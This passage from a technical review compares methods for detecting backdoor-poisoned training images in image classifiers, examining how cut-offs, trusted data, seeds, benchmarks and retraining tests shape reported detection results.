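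The original rule would also remove the whole target class in five of the other eight attacks on Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE's average TPR on that dataset would rise from 66.1% to at least 87.3%, slightly above the 87.0% of CT, the best of the eight older detectors. SPECTRE's place in the comparison therefore depends more on the cut-off and the supplied facts than on how well it ranks images. The higher TPR would not make it a better detector, since anyone who knows the target class can delete it without running a detector.

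### Thirty trusted images per class

In the same comparison, Yang and colleagues gave 30 trusted images per class to every method that uses them. FLARE uses none and did not receive the target class or the number of poisoned samples, so it had the least information of the nine detectors.

Thirty images per class may also be more than a defender can collect. On Tiny ImageNet, that is 6,000 trusted images, equal to 6% of the training set. Yuan and colleagues gave each method 10 per class, taken from the test set. Test images come from the same source as the clean training data, but images a defender collects elsewhere might not match it as closely.

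Giving every method the same number of trusted images doesn't help them all equally. AGPD can work with one per class, while SCAn has to estimate a covariance matrix from them. Yang and colleagues varied the number for SCR, their own detector, from 3 to 50 per class, and its TPR levelled off at around 30. The default is therefore a good choice for SCR, but not necessarily for the other detectors.

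Part of SCR's improvement comes from its cut-off, which depends directly on the number of trusted images. SCR scores the trusted images of a class and flags training images whose scores exceed

mean + *t*(*m*) · SD · √(1 + 1/*m*),

where *m* is the number of trusted images, the mean and SD (standard deviation) are those of their scores, and *t*(*m*) is the 99th percentile of Student's *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. With 3 trusted images, a sample has to score 8.0 standard deviations above the mean before SCR flags it. With 10 this falls to 3.0, with 30 to 2.5 and with 50 to 2.4. A defender with very few trusted images therefore misses poisoned samples that are only moderately unusual, and going from 30 to 50 hardly changes the cut-off.

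### Tests on unpoisoned data

A defender usually doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, so false alarms on clean data matter. Tamang ran clustering on clean data five times per dataset. It flagged nothing on PneumoniaMNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 3.46% of the images with one seed and 3.00% with another.

Tamang has not confirmed an explanation but suggests that some networks happen to form groups within a class, such as visual subtypes, that 2-means then separates. The numbers are consistent with this, because 3.46% and 3.00% of the dataset would be 34.6% and 30.0% of a single class. Each false alarm could come from one class whose smaller cluster fell just under the detector's 35% size limit.

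If so, changing the limit would not solve the problem. At a global poisoning rate of 5%, poisoned samples make up 33.3% of the target class, which lies between those two values. A limit high enough to flag the poisoned cluster would also flag at least one clean cluster.

Five runs are also too few to estimate how often such false alarms occur. On CIFAR-10, two of the five runs had a false alarm, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85% for the true rate. On PneumoniaMNIST, none of the five did, but the interval still extends to 52%. If the true rate on CIFAR-10 is 40%, a researcher who runs only one clean test has a 60% chance of seeing no false alarm.

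The same detector can also give very different results on clean data in different papers. In *FLARE*, Activation Clustering flagged 7.31% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10, while the average over Tamang's five runs is 1.3%. The decision rule may be the reason, because Tamang's size limit keeps most clusters in clean classes from being flagged.

The silhouette score, another of Activation Clustering's decision rules, can also fail to distinguish clean data from data containing backdoor samples. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the scores of clean image sets overlapped with those of sets that mixed clean images and backdoor samples, and many clean sets scored higher than mixed ones. However, the backdoors were found in normally trained models, which had not learned them from poisoned data as Activation Clustering assumes.

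SCR flagged nothing on the clean versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. This result depends on the class-screening step, which lets a class through only if its shift is more than 10 median absolute deviations above the median across all classes.

Without that step, SCR's average FPR of 47% to 63% on the poisoned datasets is far above the roughly 1% that its cut-off should allow in a clean class. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the direction of the shift to the same training images it then scores. Those images tend to score high even when clean, while the trusted images that set the cut-off do not. If the screening step wrongly passed a single clean CIFAR-10 class, SCR might therefore discard around half of that class's 5,000 images. The main results include no clean-data test for the other eight detectors, so it is unclear whether SCR does better or worse than they do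 on clean data.

### Seeds, classes and networks

The choice of classes can reverse a ranking. Hayase and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned samples on nine other pairs of source and target classes. For two of the pairs, the detectors removed these numbers of poisoned samples:

| Source and target | Spectral Signatures | Clustering with the oracle | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
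| cars relabelled as horses | 195 | 237 | 500 |
| cats relabelled as ships | 491 | 355 | 500 |

Clustering did better than Spectral Signatures on the first pair and much worse on the second. A paper that tested only one of these pairs could have reported its result as a general finding.

The class pair may also affect which layer works best. For some pairs in Hayase and colleagues' wider tests, no detector worked well. They suspect that for these pairs the network merges clean and poisoned representations before the layer they examined. If they are right, an earlier layer would have given better results, and a comparison that uses one layer for all attacks understates how well detectors can do on some of them.

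Random seeds can affect the network and the detector differently. In one of Tamang's PneumoniaMNIST runs at a 10% poisoning rate, the trained network classified only 46.8% of clean test images correctly. Always answering "pneumonia" would have scored 64.2%. Yet clustering found at least 466 of the 471 poisoned samples in every run at that rate. Because a detector can score well even when the network is useless as a classifier, experimenters should report clean accuracy for every run.

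An average over seeds can also hide the fact that a detector works on some seeds and fails completely on others, as Activation Clustering probably did in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues left out the variation between their ten runs because they found it small, so readers can't check individual detectors for this pattern.

Yang and colleagues tested SCR on four network architectures. On each dataset, its average TPR stayed above 98.9% and its average FPR stayed below 2%. They compared it with the other detectors only on ResNet-18. Other detectors may depend more on the network, as Spectral Signatures did against Adap-Blend in tests by Qi and colleagues.

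### What shared benchmarks fix

Shared benchmarks are meant to remove many of these differences. BackdoorBench, the largest of those discussed here, provides common code for attacks and defences, and its first release covered about 8,000 combinations. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings. The target is always class 0, the random seed is 0, and networks train for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. Activation Clustering reduces representations to 10 dimensions, and Spectral Signatures removes the images in a class that score above the 85th percentile.

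Wu and colleagues chose not to tune each method for each test. One reason is that tuning would take a lot of work, since many methods have several settings with no known range of sensible values. The other is that a defender would have no way to find the best values, so a method should not get credit for results that depend on careful tuning. They use the values recommended in each method's original paper where there are any. Otherwise they look for values that roughly reproduce that paper's published results and keep them for all other tests.

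This treats methods consistently, but a fixed value can suit one poisoning rate better than another. Removing 15% of a class works for Spectral Signatures when the class contains 500 poisoned samples and 5,000 clean ones. At a global rate of 10%, the target class has about 10,000 images, half of them poisoned. Even with a perfect ranking, removing 15% would catch only 1,500 of the 5,000 poisoned samples, or 30%.

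Because BackdoorBench uses a single seed and target class, it also can't show how much results vary. Wu and colleagues reran some of the tests with five seeds and found that most trends held. One exception was Neural Cleanse, which repairs a model only if it first detects a backdoor. Its results varied widely because that decision changed from run to run. Detectors that must first identify the target class could have the same problem.

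BackdoorBench's 2022 results give the final model's accuracy and ASR but not how many poisoned samples each detector found, which also makes it harder to compare sample detectors.

Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, BackdoorBench's version of the BadNets attack reached an ASR of 74.7%, while Tamang's version averaged 91.7%. Only Tamang's would qualify under the 80% rule of Yang and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is the trigger's position. Both versions use a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, but BackdoorBench puts it right in the bottom right corner, while Tamang leaves a margin of two pixels. Many training recipes shift or crop images at random, which can cut off a patch at the edge, but Tamang used no such augmentation.

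Reported success rates for one-pixel attacks differ even more. With a single white pixel and a 10% poisoning rate, Wu and colleagues report an ASR of 64.6%. Hayase and colleagues reached 94.2% with only 500 poisoned samples, but they used trucks alone as the source class, so their network had to learn the trigger on one kind of image.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that began at IBM, implements Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures but does not prescribe an experiment. Users choose the network, the attack, the rule for picking the poisoned cluster and the expected share of poisoned samples, so two papers can use the same code in different experiments.

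An earlier comparison, *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Data Poisoning Defenses* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019), used CIFAR-10 throughout and assumed that the defender has the poisoned training set. It also introduced a new detector and rated it above the earlier ones. As in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the researchers who set the conditions had also designed the top-rated detector.

### One detector, different scores

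Published results for Activation Clustering against a small fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 range from 0% to 100%:

| Experiment | Trigger | Poisoned samples | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | patch | 150 | 100.0% |
| Hayase and colleagues | one pixel | 500 | 75.0% |
| Tamang | patch | 500 | 91.6% |
| Tamang | patch | 2,500 | 96.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | patch | 2,500 | 96.8% |
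| Tamang | patch | 5,000 | 0.0% |

The two lowest scores are probably poor evidence of whether 2-means separated the samples, because the 75.0% comes from the random draw and the 0.0% from the 35% size limit.

The difference between 100.0% and 91.6% may be due to backdoor strength. The ASR was 99.9% in the experiment by Qi and colleagues and 91.7% in Tamang's. At both lower poisoning rates, the share of poisoned samples that Tamang's clustering found was also within a percentage point of the ASR. This would make sense if the clustering mostly missed samples on which the trigger did not work, but nobody has checked this.

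Activation Clustering also has conflicting results on MNIST. Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 99.96% with 10% of each class poisoned. When Lin and colleagues made the target class twice as large as the others, the method detected 61.8% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the clean ones. If Lin and colleagues used a global poisoning rate of 0.3%, as in a related MNIST experiment, poisoned samples made up about 1.6% of the target class, compared with 10% in the original test. This could account for much of the difference.

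Spectral Signatures has one of the lowest scores because of its cut-off. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, it flagged only about 1,425 images and so found only 28.0% of the Blended samples on CIFAR-10. 1,425 is 15% of 9,500, the size the target class would have if the attacker drew the poisoned samples evenly from all ten classes, including the target. The number therefore matches BackdoorBench's setting for Spectral Signatures. Yuan and colleagues also took their attack settings from BackdoorBench.

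The same numbers suggest that the Spectral Signatures results relied on knowing the target class. Removing 15% of the other nine classes as well would have given an FPR of at least 13.5%, but the published FPR is 0.05%. Yuan and colleagues therefore seem to have filtered only the target class or counted only the images flagged there. Either choice gives a far lower FPR than a defender who filters every class could expect.

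Zhang and colleagues report a similar TPR for Spectral Signatures against Blended, 32.9% of 2,500 poisoned samples. The problem here was poor ranking rather than the cut-off, since the method flagged about 2,900 images, with an FPR of 4.4%, and roughly seven in ten of them were clean.

Yuan and colleagues report a TPR of 0% for Beatrix against SIG, while Yang and colleagues report 99.4%. This disagreement has several possible causes. Yuan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the dataset, which is half of the target class, and supplied 10 trusted images per class. Yang and colleagues poisoned 1%, a tenth of the class, and supplied 30. Running Beatrix at both poisoning rates with both numbers of trusted images would take four experiments and show which difference matters more.

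## Whether removing flagged samples removes the backdoor

A network trained on the cleaned data learns from the poisoned samples that are left, so recall doesn't show whether it will still have a backdoor. A detector with 99% recall leaves 5 poisoned samples if the attack used 500, but 50 if it used 5,000.

### How many poisoned samples are enough

The SPECTRE experiments of 2021 were an early demonstration of how much the remaining number matters. Hayase and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with between 15 and 500 poisoned samples and trained a 32-layer ResNet on the result. Without any defence, three of their attacks had these ASRs:

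| Poisoned samples | 15 | 31 | 62 | 125 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altered pixel | 0.1% | 7.5% | 33.1% | 62.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.3% | 31.8% | 74.4% | 91.2% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Clean-label, patches in the corners | 1.8% | 5.1% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 93.2% | 88.1% |

All three failed with 15 poisoned samples, but the wave pattern worked about a third of the time with 31. To leave at most 15, a detector needs a recall of at least 97% if there are 500 poisoned samples and 99.7% if there are 5,000. Leaving 15 may not be safe on every dataset, since Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor in severely imbalanced MNIST with 18.

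For the one-pixel attack, Hayase and colleagues also retrained the network after each detector had removed its images. The clustering column comes from their modified version of Activation Clustering, which draws images at random from one cluster. Each cell gives the number of poisoned samples removed and the ASR after retraining:

| Poisoned samples | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
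|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471, 0.4% | 375, 82.0% | 500, 0.0% |
| 250 | 103, 88.0% | 54, 90.4% | 249, 0.1% |
| 125 | 0, 83.4% | 11, 84.2% | 122, 0.0% |
| 62 | 0, 51.9% | 2, 29.7% | 59, 0.0% |
| 31 | 0, 2.3% | 0, 1.0% | 30, 0.0% |

Spectral Signatures removed 94% of the 500 poisoned samples, and the backdoor disappeared. When there were 250 poisoned samples, it removed 41% of them, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 88%. Clustering found 75% of the 500 poisoned samples, but the backdoor still worked. When there were only 31 poisoned samples, Spectral Signatures found none of them, yet the retrained network had almost no backdoor.

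### Several triggers in one attack

Hayase and colleagues also tested an *m*-way pixel attack, which divides the poisoned samples into *m* groups and alters a different pixel in each. At test time, the attacker alters all *m* pixels at once, which makes the trigger stronger than in any training image. With three groups and 500 poisoned samples in total, altering one pixel at test time gave an ASR of 74.2%, and altering all three gave 99.0%.

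Dividing the poisoned samples spreads their effect on the representations over several directions, but Spectral Signatures examines only one. It removed only 172 of the 500 poisoned samples in the two-way attack and 147 in the three-way attack, and the ASR after retraining was 91.4% and 97.0%, respectively. SPECTRE removed 495 and 486, and the ASR fell to 0.0% in both cases.

SPECTRE did less well on some other pairs of classes. The next table compares the poisoned samples it missed in three-way attacks of 500 with a complete three-way attack of 125 on the same classes:

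| Source and target | Left by SPECTRE | ASR after retraining | ASR of 125 poisoned samples, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| planes relabelled as trucks | 126 | 57.6% | 86.8% |
| dogs relabelled as cats | 100 | 14.6% | 53.3% |
| frogs relabelled as birds | 200 | 4.8% | 20.8% |

In all three cases, the missed samples planted a weaker backdoor than the complete attack, even when there were more of them. This may be because detectors tend to miss samples on which the trigger had little effect, and those samples may also have less effect on a new network trained on them. If so, judging the remaining risk by the number of missed samples would overestimate it.

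Two other studies fit this explanation. In one attack by Tran and colleagues, 57 of 250 poisoned samples remained, but the ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) estimate the trigger, subtract it from every image in the suspected class, and remove the images whose predicted class changes. This method therefore misses only the poisoned samples that the network assigns to the target class even without the estimated trigger. In one of their attacks, 85 of 500 poisoned samples remained and the ASR was 3.5%. In another, 26 remained but the ASR was 4.9%, the highest in any of their tests.

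### Counts for the label-consistent attacks

For the clean-label attacks of Turner and colleagues, Hayase and colleagues report how many poisoned samples each detector removed, but not the ASR after retraining. These attacks add a small black-and-white patch to each corner of an image as the trigger and distort the image to make it hard to classify. The distortion is a perturbation of limited total size (ℓ2), a perturbation that changes each pixel by a limited amount (ℓ∞), or a blend with another class made by a generative network (GAN).

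| Distortion | Poisoned samples | ASR, no defence | Spectral Signatures removed | Clustering removed | SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| ℓ2 | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| ℓ2 | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| ℓ∞ | 250 | 89.4% | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| ℓ∞ | 125 | 74.4% | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| ℓ∞ | 62 | 47.2% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| GAN | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
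| GAN | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| GAN | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

With 500 poisoned samples, all three detectors removed every one, whatever the distortion. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned sample in the attacks listed here, so retraining would have added little. The counts for the other two detectors leave some doubt about whether the backdoor was removed. Clustering left 110 poisoned samples in the largest ℓ2 attack in the table, and the backdoor probably survived, because 62 were enough for an ASR of 85.6%. In the ℓ∞ attack of the same size, it left only 5, probably too few to keep the backdoor working.

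### Controls for a retraining test

The ASR can also change when a detector has removed no poisoned samples. Spectral Signatures removed only clean images in two pixel attacks with 125 poisoned samples each, yet the ASR fell from 61.6% to 34.8% in the three-way attack and rose from 62.7% to 83.4% in the one-way attack. Chance differences between training runs are a likelier cause of both changes than the loss of clean images, to which Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise. Removing 188 clean images from the target class raises its poisoned fraction only from 2.4% to 2.5%, and the loss of clean images doesn't explain the fall.

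Yang and colleagues included three controls when they retrained ResNet-18 without the images SCR had flagged. Random removal deletes as many images from each class as SCR did. Oracle removal deletes exactly the poisoned samples. The third control trains on the original data from before the attack.

| Dataset | Training data | Clean accuracy | ASR | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | after random removal | 94.58% | 93.56% | 92.55% |
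| CIFAR-10 | after oracle removal | 94.87% | 1.11% | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | after SCR | 94.61% | 0.54% | 92.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | original clean data | 94.97% | – | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | after random removal | 74.34% | 66.52% | 74.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | after oracle removal | 74.62% | 0.20% | 89.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | after SCR | 74.75% | 0.08% | 86.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | original clean data | 74.54% | – | 87.00% |
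| Tiny ImageNet | after random removal | 62.87% | 59.59% | 67.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | after oracle removal | 62.98% | 1.12% | 88.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | after SCR | 63.11% | 0.12% | 85.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet | original clean data | 62.96% | – | 82.00% |

Random removal tests whether retraining on a smaller target class weakens the backdoor by itself. It did not on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 93.56% after random removal and 0.54% after SCR. The lower ASRs after random removal on the other two datasets probably reflect how many images SCR removed there. For the BadNets attack on Tiny ImageNet, SCR's published rates imply that it flagged about 1,060 of the 1,500 images in the target class. Removing that many at random would leave about 290 poisoned images and only 150 clean ones, which would weaken the backdoor and make the class harder to learn.

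Oracle removal shows what a perfect detector would achieve. No poisoned samples remain, so any remaining ASR comes from ordinary classification errors. SCR's even lower ASR isn't evidence that it removed the backdoor more completely, because SCR also discards clean images of the target class, which probably makes the network slightly less likely to predict that class for any image. Ordinary errors can be much more frequent than they are here. In one of Tran and colleagues' attacks, the ASR was 8.3% after the detector had removed every poisoned sample, and a network trained on clean data reached 8.0% on the same triggered images.

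Comparing against a model trained on the original clean data shows how much the attack still reduces accuracy after cleaning. A dirty-label attack that relabels existing images removes them from their original classes, and deleting the relabeled images doesn't restore them. Oracle removal leaves the same images missing, so comparing against it can't reveal the effect of losing them. On all three datasets, overall accuracy after SCR was within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy with the original data, or above it.

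Overall accuracy can hide damage to the target class, where most of SCR's false positives are likely to fall. On Tiny ImageNet, random removal lowered target-class accuracy by 20.7 points compared with oracle removal, but overall accuracy by only 0.11 points, because the class makes up 0.5% of the test set. SCR's target-class accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 points below that of oracle removal on the three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 3.8 points higher than with the original data, but each class there has only 50 test images, so the difference is less than two images.

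If the CIFAR-10 averages cover all twelve attacks, an average ASR of 0.54% means that no single attack kept an ASR above about 6.5%. The retraining table shows that SCR's recall was high enough to remove the backdoors, but it doesn't include the other eight detectors, so it doesn't show whether a detector with lower recall would have failed.

### The cost of lost clean data

Several experiments suggest that many clean images can be removed from the training data without much reducing a network's overall accuracy. After Tran and colleagues removed 7,500 images and retrained, their networks reached 92.4% to 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, the defence discarded 20.9% of the clean images in the target class, and overall accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 90.4% for a network trained on clean data.

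The same can be true of much larger datasets. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that removing 10% of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images, and retraining from scratch had little effect on clean performance.

These are overall accuracies, so they could hide a loss in one class, as on Tiny ImageNet. The same number of false positives also removes a larger share of a small class. For example, 500 images are a tenth of a CIFAR-10 class but all of a CIFAR-100 class.

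Reporting the total number of images removed helps show how many clean images are lost. *SAGE* (2026) reports this total for attacks that poison data without a trigger. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned samples, its method removed between 769 and 995 images on average, including more than 480 of the poisoned ones. An older method, Meta-Sift, removed 1,000 images but caught at most 105 poisoned samples, and another, EPIC, removed more than 9,000 images in some tests.

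### Relabelling instead of removing

Chen and colleagues proposed a repair that keeps the poisoned images. The defender relabels each one with its source class, then continues training the network on them. A patched truck labelled "truck" works like a cover sample, because the network learns from it that the trigger doesn't make an image a bird.

They tested this on MNIST with 33% poisoning. Training on the relabelled images alone converged after 14 epochs (passes through the data), while training from scratch on the full dataset took 80. Before the repair, the error rate for each digit on a mixture of clean and triggered test images was 31% to 35%, and afterwards it was at most 1.6%.

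How much time relabelling saves depends on how the defender finds the source class. Exclusionary reclassification can identify it but requires training a new network without the suspicious cluster. If the cluster contains nearly all the poisoned samples, that new network is already a clean replacement. Relabelling saves more time if the defender recognises the source class by looking at the images.

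Mistakes can also do more harm with relabelling than with removal. In the earlier bird example, the detector wrongly flagged 120 clean images. Deleting them loses 120 bird images, but relabelling them as trucks adds 120 false labels. If the poisoned samples come from several classes, each one needs its own correct label. This difficulty didn't arise in the MNIST test, because every digit's poisoned samples came from a single other digit. Relabelling can't repair a clean-label attack, because the poisoned samples already have the right labels.

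### Does retraining measure the detector or the attack?

One objection to comparing detectors by ASR after retraining is that ASR also depends on the attack. Spectral Signatures missed all 31 poisoned samples in the one-pixel attack, but ASR after retraining was still low because the attack had barely worked in the first place. A detector that misses 31 wave-pattern samples may leave a backdoor that works a third of the time.

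*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) reports that models retrained without the samples its detector flagged could still have a high ASR for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and for a blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet. The paper presents its method as a way to identify poisoned samples and does not recommend retraining. Identifying these samples can still be useful without retraining, for example to alert a defender or trace who supplied the images.

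Xiang and colleagues describe the defender's ultimate goal as a network that has no backdoor and performs well on ordinary images. By that standard, a detector can miss a few poisoned samples without failing if those samples do no harm, but it fails if it finds 75% of the poisoned samples and leaves an ASR of 82%.

The reply is convincing for judging whether a defence works, but less so for judging which detector is better. ASR often changes little until few poisoned samples remain, then drops sharply. In the one-pixel attack with 250 poisoned samples, Spectral Signatures removed nearly twice as many as clustering, yet the two ASRs after retraining were 88.0% and 90.4%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

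Experimenters can separate the two effects by also running several smaller versions of the attack without a defence, as Hayase and colleagues did. Their 125-sample attack had an ASR of 62.7%, so an ASR of 82.0% was unsurprising after clustering left 125 of 500 poisoned samples. If a detector leaves only 10 samples and the ASR is still high, either the attack needs very few samples or the experiment's record of which images are poisoned is incomplete.
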